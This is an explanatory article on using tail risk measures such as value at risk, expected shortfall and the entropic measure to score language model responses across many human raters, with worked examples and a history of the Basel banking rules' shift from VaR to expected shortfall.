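# Choosing a tail risk measure for scoring AI responses across many raters

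## The rating table and the measures to choose from

A risk measure is a rule that turns a range of possible losses into one number, so that someone can choose between two uncertain prospects. A tail risk measure bases that number mostly or entirely on the worst outcomes, which are called the tail of the distribution. Researchers now apply these measures to the scores people give to responses from large language models, which are AI systems that write text. Developers use the scores to train a model, pick one response from several candidates, or compare models, and for each purpose they need a single number per response. They usually use the average, but it can be high even when a small group of people finds the response insulting or harmful. A tail measure is one way to give that group's scores more weight.

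### Raters, responses and losses

The rating table has a row for each rater and a column for each response. The raters stand in for the users who would receive the response. Each cell holds a loss, which is the rater's dissatisfaction with the response on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is worst. A measure takes one column and returns one number. Much of the AI literature uses rewards instead of losses, so high numbers are good and the tail is at the low end. Subtracting a 0-to-10 satisfaction score from 10 turns it into a loss.

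Complete tables are scarce. Most annotation tasks collect only three to five ratings per conversation, according to Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*. In their own dataset, however, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters answered yes, no or unsure on 16 safety criteria, so an analyst has to decide how to turn those answers into a loss. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the raters for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label on every conversation. Such filtering matters more for a tail score than for a mean, because a rater who marks everything unsafe would be in the tail of almost every column.

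*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides another full table, with 100 raters, 150 items and a continuous harm scale from 0 to 100. Dividing its ratings by ten puts them on the scale used here. The table has the structure needed here, but its items are prompts rather than responses.

Most training pipelines in effect average each column. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption they share, which is that ratings are noisy observations of one underlying quality. Averaging would be right under that assumption because the noise would cancel, but it is wrong if raters differ for lasting reasons.

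*PluriHarms* gives some evidence that raters disagree for lasting reasons. Raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, and more educated raters gave lower ones. But rater traits alone explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, and about 7% when Li and colleagues let the traits interact. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Traits could not have explained much, since most of the variation lay between prompts, but the measured traits still leave much of the disagreement unexplained. Automated scorers don't account for it either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human labels per response to open-ended queries, found that model scores correlated much less well with human ratings where the raters disagreed.

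### Three responses and their means

Suppose that 100 raters score three responses to the same prompt, using a slider that allows decimals.

- Response A: 90 raters give a loss of 2 and 10 give a loss of 4.
- Response B: 96 raters give a loss of 1 and 4 give a loss of 10.
- Response C: 95 raters give a loss of 1 and 5 give a loss of 8.2.

Response A is a little dull for everyone. B and C please nearly everybody and infuriate a few.

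Write L₁ to Lₙ for the losses in a column with n raters. The mean is their sum divided by n:

mean = (L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n

This gives 2.20 for A and 1.36 for both B and C. The four furious raters add 40 points to B's total, but 90 of A's raters are each a point less happy than B's contented majority, and those 90 points outweigh the 40. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024) describes the general problem that high values don't show up in a mean when low values offset them. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls a model unsafe if its mean error is low but its losses have a heavy upper tail.

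Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean loss penalises disagreement, but it treats values far below the mean the same as values far above it. Royset describes two loss distributions with the same mean, −1/3, and the same standard deviation, but the maximum loss is 1 in one and 1/3 in the other. Mean plus standard deviation is the same for both. Applied to ratings, this measure would penalise a response as much for delighting a minority as for enraging one. Zou and colleagues use the standard deviation across raters to gauge disagreement, but they state that they do not equate it with a measure of tail risk.

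### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile. At tail level α it is the smallest loss that at least a share α of raters do not exceed:

VaR = the smallest c such that (number of raters with loss ≤ c) / n ≥ α

It is the loss in position α × n, rounded up to a whole number, when the losses are sorted from lowest to highest. With 100 raters and α = 0.95, that is the 95th loss, which is 4 for A and 1 for B.

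For C it is also 1, but only just, because exactly 95 ratings are 1 and the 96th is 8.2. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) distinguishes a lower quantile, where the share at or below the value must reach the chosen level, from an upper quantile, where it must exceed that level. The definition above uses the lower quantile. With the upper quantile, C would score 8.2 instead of 1 from the same ratings. Anyone comparing VaR figures from two pieces of software should check which convention each uses, particularly when raters use whole numbers and many scores coincide.

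### Expected shortfall, and what to do with ties

Expected shortfall (ES) is the mean loss of the worst-off share 1 − α of raters. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) compares it with VaR. For the worst 5% of cases, VaR is the minimum loss and ES is the average loss. ES is also coherent, meaning that it satisfies four axioms, one of which VaR violates.

This measure is also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), average value at risk and superquantile. Some authors, including Löhr and colleagues, give the level as the share inside the tail, so their 0.05 is 0.95 here.

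The basic rule for a finite list is to sort the losses and average the worst ones. In A the five worst losses are all 4, so ES is 4. In B they are 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1, so ES is 8.2. In C all five are 8.2, so ES is also 8.2.

The fifth rater in B's tail is one of 96 who gave a loss of 1, and the other 95 are outside the tail. Two shortcuts mishandle this tie. The first averages every loss at or above VaR. B's VaR is 1 and nobody gave a lower loss, so this shortcut averages all 100 losses and gives the mean, 1.36. The second averages only the losses strictly above VaR. It leaves out the fifth rater and gives 10 for B, and it is undefined for A, where no loss exceeds the VaR of 4.

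The correct rule lets in just enough of the tied raters to fill the tail. It makes no difference which of them, since their losses are equal. Kisiala (2015), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk*, sets this out as a weighted average. Let Ψ be the share of raters at or below VaR, and let λ = (Ψ − α) / (1 − α). Then

ES = λ × VaR + (1 − λ) × (mean of the losses above VaR)

For B, Ψ is 0.96 and λ is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so ES = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2. For A, λ is 1, so the second term drops out.

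Royset gives an equivalent formula that is easier to put in a spreadsheet:

ES = VaR + (mean over all raters of max(0, loss − VaR)) / (1 − α)

In B, four raters exceed VaR by 9 points each, so the average excess over 100 raters is 0.36. Dividing by 0.05 gives 7.2, and adding VaR gives 8.2 again. This calculation also shows why the choice of quantile convention does not change ES. For C, the lower quantile gives 1 + 7.2 and the upper quantile gives 8.2 + 0, and both equal 8.2.

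The tail may also include a fraction of a rater. With 25 raters, as in *Artificial Hivemind*, the worst 5% is 1.25 raters. Suppose the two highest losses are 10 and 4. The exact rule counts the worst rater fully and the next at a quarter weight, so ES = (10 + 0.25 × 4) / 1.25 = 8.8. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) round the number of raters down, which gives 10. Löhr and colleagues round it up, which gives 7. Rounding hardly matters in large samples, but in this example it moves the score by up to 3 points on a 10-point scale. With 20 raters or fewer, the exact ES at 0.95 is the worst rating in the column.

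Rounding up can also introduce an error, because 1 − 0.95 comes out slightly above 0.05 in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A program that multiplies the result by 100 and rounds up will average six raters instead of five and report 7.0 for B instead of 8.2.

### The entropic measure

The entropic measure has no cut-off. Every rater enters the calculation, and the weight of a rater grows exponentially with the loss. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, give the version for a finite list, which in the present notation is

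entropic measure = (1/θ) × log[(exp(θL₁) + … + exp(θLₙ)) / n]

The aversion parameter θ is a positive number that sets how heavily large losses weigh. The measure multiplies each loss by θ, exponentiates the results, averages them, takes the natural logarithm and divides by θ. The last two steps return the result to the rating scale, so if every rater gives a loss of 3, the score is 3.

With θ = 1, a loss of 1 in B becomes 2.72 and a loss of 10 becomes 22,026. The average over 100 raters is about 884, and its logarithm, 6.78, is B's score. The four furious raters supply 99.7% of that average. In A, the ten raters at 4 supply 45% of the average, and the score is 2.49, not far above the mean.

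In machine learning, the formula is called the "tilted" loss. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) shows that it equals the mean when the parameter θ is 0 and approaches the single worst loss as θ grows. The effect of a given θ depends on the rating scale. On a 0-to-100 scale like that of *PluriHarms*, θ = 0.1 has the same effect as θ = 1 on a 0-to-10 scale.

Zou and colleagues apply the same measure to rewards, so their signs are reversed, and they prove an equivalence that gives it a more concrete meaning. In terms of losses, an adversary changes the mix of raters to maximize the average loss minus a penalty for moving away from the real mix. The maximum is the entropic measure. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one distribution is from another, divided by θ. For B at θ = 1, the adversary shifts nearly all the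 weight to the four furious raters, which raises the average loss to 9.97 and incurs a penalty of 3.19, leaving 6.78. A larger θ reduces the penalty for the same shift.

The entropic risk premium is their term for the difference between the entropic measure and the mean. It is 0.29 for A, 5.42 for B and 3.86 for C.

### Where the measures come from, and how they rank A, B and C

VaR and ES come from finance. Banks and insurers needed to know how much to hold in reserve to cover their losses, and bank regulators later moved from VaR to ES. The entropic measure comes from the economic theory of exponential utility. Sadana and colleagues trace its use as an insurance premium to Gerber in 1974, and they trace the axioms for the wider family of convex risk measures to Föllmer and Schied in 2002.

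| Measure | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.20 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| VaR (α = 0.95) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| ES (α = 0.95) | 4 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Entropic measure (θ = 1) | 2.49 | 6.78 | 5.22 |

Lower values are better, and values can only be compared within a row. B beats A on the mean and VaR. A's VaR is much worse because its ten mildly dissatisfied raters span the 95th percentile, while B's four furious raters all lie beyond it and so don't affect B's VaR. A beats B on ES and the entropic measure.

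Only the entropic measure gives B and C different scores. The five worst losses add up to 41 in both columns, and ES depends only on that total. The entropic measure depends on how the losses are distributed among raters, because its exponential counts a loss of 10 about six times as much as a loss of 8.2. Four raters at 10 therefore outweigh five at 8.2, though whether they should is an ethical judgment.

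The ranking of A and B also depends on the parameters. At α = 0.80, the tail contains 20 raters and ES is 3.0 for A and 2.8 for B, so B ranks ahead again. B also ranks ahead on the entropic measure at θ = 0.1, with 1.57 compared with 2.22 for A.

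## Deciding which distribution the tail belongs to

The scores for A, B and C each summarise one column of the rating table, so their tails consist of people. Many papers on language models also report a CVaR or a "tail risk", but they compute it over prompts or a model's repeated outputs. The formula is the same, but a low result over prompts or outputs can hide an angry minority of people, just as a mean can.

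### Raters, prompts and outputs

A *rater tail* contains the people who liked a response least. Zou and colleagues use one to select responses, since they compute their entropic value across the users or raters of a single candidate response.

A *prompt tail* contains the prompts on which a model did worst, with one score per prompt. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026), for example, combines three AI judges' verdicts on each response and then takes ES at 0.95 over 901 prompts. Zou and colleagues report both kinds of tail.

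An *output tail* exists because a model's text is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that a given query produces a harmful output. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, a batch of 500 ordinary samples has only about a 5% chance of containing a harmful output. The paper samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results, so 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of that size. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies ES to outputs. It trains a model to raise the average reward of the worst fraction of its sampled responses, using rewards from a learned reward model.

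*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a tail by the model, the metric and the distribution of prompts, so the same model has a different tail under a different prompt distribution.

Prompt and output tails suit some purposes well. A developer who fears that a model will occasionally produce instructions for a weapon needs an output tail, and differences in taste between raters hardly matter. But these tails can miss dissatisfied minorities because the pipeline first reduces each response to one score. If that score is the average over raters, B counts as 1.36, and no later step can recover the four raters at 10.

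Suppose a model answers 24 prompts with B-type responses, which have a mean loss of 1.36, and one prompt with a response that mildly bores every rater, so each gives it a loss of 3. That prompt ranks as the worst because it has the highest mean loss. The worst 5% of 25 prompts is 1.25 prompts, so ES over prompts is (3 + 0.25 × 1.36) / 1.25 = 2.67.

Instead of averaging the scores within a prompt, Abhishek and colleagues combine them with log-sum-exp, which is the entropic measure with θ = 5 on their 0-to-1 scale, or 0.5 on a 0-to-10 scale. On B's ratings, log-sum-exp gives 4.03 and averaging gives 1.36, so with log-sum-exp the prompt tail would reflect some of the minority's anger.

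### The order of aggregation

Comparing models means combining scores over both raters and prompts, and the order matters. Suppose a model gives B-type responses to 25 prompts and the same 100 raters score all of them. On every prompt, four raters give a loss of 10 and 96 give a loss of 1. The four angry raters could be the same people every time, or a different four each time, so that each rater is angry exactly once.

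| Calculation | A different four each time | The same four every time |
|---|---|---|
| Average the raters, then take ES over prompts | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Take ES over raters for each prompt, then average | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Pool all 2,500 losses, then take ES | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Average each rater's losses, then take ES over raters | 1.36 | 8.2 |

Only the last calculation distinguishes the two cases. When the anger rotates, every rater has one loss of 10 and 24 losses of 1, which average 34/25 = 1.36. Since all raters have the same average, ES is also 1.36. When the same four raters are always angry, they average 10 and everyone else averages 1, so ES is 8.2. Intermediate cases fall between these scores. For example, if 20 raters take turns being angry, four at a time, each of those 20 averages 2.8, so ES is also 2.8.

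The difference can reverse a decision. A system that chooses between an A-type and a B-type response by minimising ES one prompt at a time will always pick A, because A's ES is 4 and B's is 8.2. If the same four raters are always the angry ones, this cuts their loss from 10 to 4 or less. If the anger rotates through all the raters, it leaves every rater worse off over the 25 prompts, because A never gives anyone a loss below 2, while B gives each of them an average loss of 1.36.

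That argument assumes that a person's good responses make up for the bad one. For tone or style, they probably do. But if a loss of 10 represents medical advice that injures someone, 24 pleasant answers don't make up for it, and the prompt-by-prompt figure is the better guide.

Averaging each rater's losses first also requires a record of who gave which rating, and raters who scored many of the same prompts. The DICES dataset meets both conditions. Preference data for training usually do not, because developers typically collect them without keeping annotator identifiers (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026, *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*). Without identifiers, nobody can tell whether the same people are angry across prompts or different people are angry each time.

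### What the numbers on the scale mean

Raters often choose between labels, which the analyst then converts to numbers. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) codes answers to whether a comment is offensive as 0 for "no", 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes", and treats graded ratings as equally spaced. The labels are ordered, but they don't establish that the step from "maybe" to "yes" is as large as the step from "no" to "maybe".

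VaR is one rater's loss, so any relabelling that keeps the order of the labels also keeps the VaR ranking of the responses. ES and the entropic measure add or exponentiate the losses, so their rankings can also depend on the spacing between labels.

Suppose the losses of 1, 2, 4 and 10 in A and B are codes for four labels, and the analyst changes the top code from 10 to 4.5. The order of the labels is the same, and VaR is still 4 for A and 1 for B. But B's ES falls to (4 × 4.5 + 1) / 5 = 3.8, which is below A's 4.0 and puts B ahead. B also overtakes A on the entropic measure with θ = 1, falling from 6.78 to 1.83 while A stays at 2.49. B leads on ES whenever the top code is below 4.75, and on the entropic measure whenever it is below about 5.5.

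Changing the rating scale's unit or zero point does not change ES rankings, or entropic rankings if θ is rescaled with the unit. The mean also depends on the spacing of the scale, so this dependence is no reason to go back to averages.

In *SHARP*, changing the scale reverses the order of two models. Abhishek and colleagues compute a harm score between 0 and 1 for each prompt and then convert it to −log(1 − score), which keeps the prompts in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly higher ES than Qwen3-235B on the original scores (0.971 against 0.967), but a slightly lower one after the conversion (3.868 against 3.895). The gaps are tiny, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that their data cannot separate some neighbouring models. They prefer the converted scale because most models bunch above 0.96 on the original one, which makes the converted scale more convenient but does not show that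 it measures harm better.

Anyone who reports ES on labelled ratings should therefore try several plausible spacings and say whether the ranking changes. Labels that describe consequences, such as "I would stop using this product", make a spacing easier to defend. Another option is to report the share of raters who chose the worst label, which needs no spacing.

Zhang and Çöltekin's opposition index also uses shares. It is twice the smaller of the shares at the low and high ends of the scale, multiplied by one minus the share in the middle. An even split between the two ends scores 1, and B scores 2 × 0.04 × 1 = 0.08. The index therefore detects two large opposed camps well but a small angry minority poorly.

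### Raters who use the scale differently

Even with a well-chosen scale, one person's 8 may be another's 5. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average aesthetic ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a 1-to-5 scale, equivalent to a gap of about 3.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The share of each annotator's ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. A habitually harsh scorer's ratings will keep landing in the tail even if the responses bother that person no more than they bother others.

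The usual remedy is to normalise each rater's losses by subtracting that rater's average, and often by dividing by their standard deviation as well. For a tail score, this can be worse than leaving the losses alone. When the same four raters are angry at all 25 responses, each has an average loss of 10, so subtracting the average turns all their losses into 0. The other 96 raters' losses also become 0, so every response gets an ES of 0. Dividing by the standard deviation is impossible here because no rater's losses vary.

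When different raters are angry on different prompts, normalising changes each rater's losses of 10 to 8.64 and losses of 1 to −0.36, so ES for each prompt is (4 × 8.64 − 0.36) / 5 = 6.84. Normalising therefore removes lasting dissatisfaction from the score while keeping most of the occasional dissatisfaction.

The damage is smaller if the table also contains responses that the four raters like, because the correction preserves their preference for those responses. But a rater who dislikes everything a model writes will always look as content as anyone else. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether a rater scores harshly or is badly served by the model. It is safer to estimate each rater's scoring habits only from separate calibration items, such as a few obviously good and obviously bad responses. This still assumes that raters would agree about those items if they used the scale in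 the same way.

### What pairwise comparisons leave out

Asking raters which of two responses is better avoids the scale, and most training data already take this form. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* also found that comparisons were more consistent than ratings. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when derived from comparisons, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when derived from ratings. However, a comparison does not record how strongly a rater feels.

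In a vote between A and B, the 96 contented raters prefer B and the four furious ones prefer A, so B wins 96 to 4. The result would be the same if those four had given B a loss of 4.1 instead of 10, but ES would then rank B first.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two responses with the same average utility. One has a utility of 2 for every rater, and the other has a utility of 3 for half the raters and 1 for the rest. An egalitarian objective prefers the first response. But the vote is split 50–50, as it would be if every rater were indifferent and answered at random.

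Collecting more votes of this kind does not help if each rater contributes only one. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this with a population in which half the raters have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every pair of responses then gets a 50–50 vote, whatever each half prefers.

In Ge and colleagues' model, a rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, where the weights form a unit vector that differs between raters. They show that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the best average utility, but not the spread of utilities around that average. With two comparisons per rater, a researcher can recover the entire distribution of tastes. In the population of two opposed camps, for example, each question on its own splits the raters evenly,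 but the share who answer yes to both is half if the same camp says yes each time and zero if the camps switch answers. One comparison per rater is also enough if raters report whether their preference is strong, for almost any definition of "strong".

Another solution is to have raters choose among three responses. Suppose half the raters value three responses at 3, 0 and −3, the other half value them at −3, 0 and 3, and everyone chooses with some randomness, according to the standard logit formula. Raters split evenly on all three pairs. But when they pick the best of the three, only about 5% choose the middle one, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues show that such choices reveal the whole distribution of tastes if rewards are linear in the features and the responses are varied enough. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*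 describes a related proof that two-way comparisons carry no information about correlations between preferences, whereas rankings of three can reveal them.

These positive results depend on strong assumptions. Ge and colleagues let the researcher find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction, which real text may not allow. They also give every rater a vector of length one, so no rater can care more overall than another, but a tail score depends on such differences. Even estimates of the mean are less reliable outside this model. Halpern and colleagues point out that when raters choose with some randomness, one generally cannot tell from vote shares which of two responses has the higher average utility. The negative results on spread are more robust because they appear under several models. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the usual estimators,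 which minimise an average loss over the data, cannot consistently estimate the variance between users without information about the annotators.

It also helps to ask the same rater the same question twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that an even split can come from lasting disagreement, from noise, or from people with no preference who had to choose anyway. An option to abstain reveals the share with no preference, and repeated questions reveal the lasting disagreement. If two different raters disagree 50% of the time, and a rater asked twice gives a different answer 10% of the time, the gap of 40 percentage points is due to stable differences between people. The proof assumes that the second answer is independent of the first once the rater's tastes are known, so raters who remember their first answer would make disagreement look more lasting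 than it is.

Comparisons also omit the overall level, so a rater who hates both responses equally looks the same as one who loves both equally. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study models that predict a mean reward and a spread for each response, and show that pairwise data don't determine the zero point or the unit. They solve this by labeling each response as good, normal or bad, which amounts to using two thresholds. For example, if 90% of raters give a loss below 7 and 50% give a loss below 3, only one bell curve fits, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 3.1.

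Assuming a bell curve seriously restricts tail scores. In B, 96% of raters are below 3 and the same 96% are below 7, but a bell curve always has a larger share below 7 than below 3. Fang and colleagues also generated their labels with reward models and AI judges, since existing preference datasets often lack such labels. Direct ratings with rater identifiers are still the most informative data about a small group of furious raters.

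### Whom the raters represent

A rater tail is only useful if the raters resemble the people who will receive the response. According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model must generalise from sampled annotators to the wider population of users, as well as to new prompts and new responses. If a group is rarer in the panel than among users, weights can correct for it. Each rater's weight is their group's share of users divided by its share of the panel. ES then includes raters from the worst loss downwards until their weights add up to 5% of the total, counting only part of the last rater's weight if necessary.

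Suppose B's four furious raters all belong to a group that makes up ten of the 100 raters. The scores then depend heavily on how common that group is among users.

| Group's share of users | Weighted share of furious raters | Mean | VaR (α = 0.95) | ES (α = 0.95) | Entropic measure (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1% | 1.09 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.41 |
| 10% | 4% | 1.36 | 1 | 8.2 | 6.78 |
| 20% | 8% | 1.72 | 10 | 10 | 7.48 |

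The mean changes by about 0.6 across the table and ES by 7.2. VaR stays at 1 until the furious share passes 5%, then jumps to 10. An error in the weights that would hardly affect an average can therefore greatly change a tail score.

The right population also depends on the prompt. A question about fasting during Ramadan comes mostly from people who fast, so weighting raters to match all of a chatbot's users would give too little influence to those who will read the answer. For a score that covers many prompts, the analyst must decide whether to count people or messages. If the analyst counts messages, someone who sends 100 a day has 100 times the influence of someone who sends one.

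Weighting by age, sex or education assumes that the raters in a group represent the users in it. The *PluriHarms* data cast doubt on this, since rater traits explained so little of the disagreement. For some prompts, it may work better to group raters by experience, such as whether they have had an eating disorder when the prompt is about dieting. If the panel has nobody from such a group, weighting cannot add the group's losses to the tail, and the only remedy is to recruit raters from it.

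## Scoring by a quantile, and why bank regulators moved away from it

In the weighting example, B's VaR stayed at 1 until the furious share passed 5%, then jumped to 10. This all-or-nothing behaviour explains part of a quantile's appeal and most of its problems.

### The case for a quantile

B's VaR of 1 means that at least 95 of the 100 raters gave a loss of 1 or less. People can understand that without a formula, and a developer can promise that, if the raters resemble the users, about 95% of users should have a loss of 1 or less. Companies that run websites make similar promises about loading times. ES is harder to interpret this way because a score of 8.2 can mean that the five highest losses were all 8.2, or that four were 10 and one was 1. An entropic score of 6.78 can't be translated into a number of dissatisfied people.

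VaR is also robust to outliers. Suppose 99 raters give a loss of 1 and one rater clicks 10 by mistake, or gives every response a 10 in protest. VaR is still 1, but ES rises from 1 to 2.8 and the entropic measure at θ = 1 rises from 1 to 5.41. Careless raters are common enough for this to matter. Aroyo and colleagues had to drop 19 people from the DICES panel.

This protection is limited, because a single stray rating can still move the quantile a lot. Exactly five raters are angry in C, so a stray 10 from one more rater moves the 95th loss from 1 to 8.2, but raises ES by only 0.36. The rating scale also limits how much one person can affect ES. With 100 raters, a single rating can move ES at 0.95 by at most 2 points, because the tail averages five losses and none exceeds 10. Trading losses have no such ceiling, so robustness matters less here than in finance. If careless raters are a concern,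 screening them out is better than choosing a measure that discards sincere complaints along with the mistakes.

### Losses beyond the quantile

VaR does not depend on how large the losses beyond the quantile are. If B's four furious raters had given 1.5 instead of 10, or a million on a scale with no top, VaR would still be 1. B therefore ties with a response that all 100 raters score at 1. If the other 96 raters gave B 0.9 instead of 1, B would win, even though four raters still gave it 10.

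Raising α to 0.97 would catch B, whose 97th loss is 10, but would miss a response that enraged only three raters. Every quantile leaves some raters out. ES includes them because it averages VaR over all levels from α to 1. For B, VaR is 1 at levels up to 0.96 and 10 above that, so the average from 0.95 to 1 is again 8.2.

### How bank regulators adopted VaR and then turned against it

Central banks and supervisors agree on standards through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, and each country then writes them into its own rules. One standard sets how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses, so that the losses do not reach its depositors and other creditors.

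In the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), regulators let banks measure market risk with their own models, as the industry had asked. Each bank had to compute VaR daily at the 99th percentile, for a price shock equivalent to ten trading days of price movements, using at least a year of data. Its capital charge was the previous day's VaR or three times the average VaR of the preceding 60 business days, whichever was higher.

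Some respondents thought that the multiplier of three was too high. The Committee defended it on the grounds that market prices often have fatter tails than a normal distribution, volatilities can change abruptly, and no model adequately captures exceptional events. Regulators therefore knew about the tail from the start and tried to deal with it through a safety margin. But multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order. Tripling VaR gives 12 for A and 3 for B, so B still ranks as less risky.

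The financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital to absorb their trading losses. In July 2009 the Basel Committee issued a first set of revisions, known as Basel 2.5, which added a charge based on VaR in a period of market stress. This raised the capital requirement, but the new charge was still based on a quantile. The Committee's *Fundamental review of trading book capital requirements* (2012) then proposed moving to ES. By then, according to *Hull and White on the pros and cons of expected shortfall*, regulators had been using ten-day VaR at 99% for almost 20 years.

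The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (October 2013) set out detailed rules and gave the reasons for the change, mainly that VaR could not capture tail risk. The Committee also wrote that the ten-day VaR calculation had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk".

Suppose a bank collects $1 million for a contract that requires it to pay $200 million if an event with a 0.5% chance happens within ten days. In the other 99.5% of cases the bank keeps the $1 million, so VaR at 99% shows a gain of $1 million. It would show the same gain if the payout were $2 billion. A bank whose capital charge depends on VaR can sell this contract without holding any capital against it, which gives it an incentive to do so.

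ES at 97.5% averages the worst 2.5% of cases. A fifth of them are losses of $199 million and the rest are gains of $1 million, so ES is $39 million. With the larger payout, ES is $399 million.

### Why the level fell to 97.5%

If the Committee had kept the level at 99%, ES would have been at least as high as VaR for every portfolio, and usually higher. It chose 97.5% because it judged that this level would capture about as much risk as the old threshold.

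The calculation for a normal distribution confirms this. VaR at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. ES at level α is the height of the standard bell curve at the α quantile, divided by 1 − α. The 97.5% quantile is 1.96 and the curve's height there is 0.0584, so ES is 0.0584 / 0.025 = 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. ES at 99% is 2.67.

The match disappears when losses jump sharply within the tail. For the contract above, VaR at 99% is a gain of $1 million and ES at 97.5% is a loss of $39 million. The same can happen with ratings. If 99 raters give a loss of 1 and one gives a loss of 10, VaR at 0.99 is 1, but ES at 0.975 is (10 + 1.5 × 1) / 2.5 = 4.6. The Basel levels therefore can't be used to infer which VaR and ES levels match in a rating table.

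### Objections to the switch

Models and Risk's *An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* found little practical difference between the old measure and the new one, expected shortfall (ES). The two were essentially the same under a normal distribution, and ES was at most about 10% higher with fatter tails. Since normal-type models are probably the most common in the industry, the evaluation concluded that banks would gain nothing from the change.

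That criticism is right about such models. Under a bell curve, VaR and ES depend only on the mean and the standard deviation, so ES contains no information about the tail that VaR lacks. The same is true of a system that predicts a mean and a spread for each response and assumes a bell curve, so its ES at 0.95 equals its VaR at about 0.98. ES helps only if the data or the model describes the tail separately. But agreement on ordinary distributions does not refute the point about incentives, which concerns portfolios that a bank assembles because VaR leaves out their worst losses.

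The Committee expected ES at 97.5% to be generally more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers, whereas Models and Risk found it more volatile than VaR. Which measure is more stable probably depends on the data. ES at 97.5% averages over more observations than lie beyond the 99% quantile, but it includes the most extreme ones at full size. In a year of about 250 trading days, that average covers only about six days.

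Paul Embrechts, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, wanted the Committee to keep VaR. *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* reports his argument that nobody can properly check ES predictions against later losses, a process called backtesting. The Committee adopted ES for capital requirements anyway, but still uses VaR for backtests.

According to *Revised Basel III better reflects bank risk, research finds*, Harald Kinateder of the University of Passau found that the 2013 rules reflected banks' true risks better than earlier versions did but were easy to game. ES has a weakness too, because it ignores the scores of raters outside the tail. A response that all 100 raters score at 4 has the same ES as A, which 90 of them score at 2.

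### Where the new rules stand

Adoption is still incomplete thirteen years after the 2013 paper. US regulators first proposed their version in 2023, withdrew it after a backlash and published a new one in March 2026. The new proposal had no effective date (Debevoise, *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan*, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026) says its ES-based measure "better accounts for tail risk" than VaR.

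As of December 6, 2026, the US rule was not final. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The Federal Reserve has scheduled that vote for December 10, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). The March proposal would also raise the threshold at which the market risk rules cover a bank's trading business from $1 billion to $5 billion.

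In May, the European Commission decided to seek permanent changes to the EU's version of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), so that European banks would not be at a disadvantage to American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). It was still settling those changes in early December (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has its own version, and market risk experts interviewed for *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) thought that small differences gave banks more reason to use internal models under the US rules.

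In those internal models, a bank computes ES from its own distribution of losses. The alternative is a standardised approach with fixed risk weights, which the Committee planned to derive using an ES method. Bank of Montreal and the Swiss bank UBS are already subject to the new rules, and both chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect even the softer, US-inspired reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). Regulators have clearly chosen ES, but there is little experience of banks calculating it for their capital requirements.

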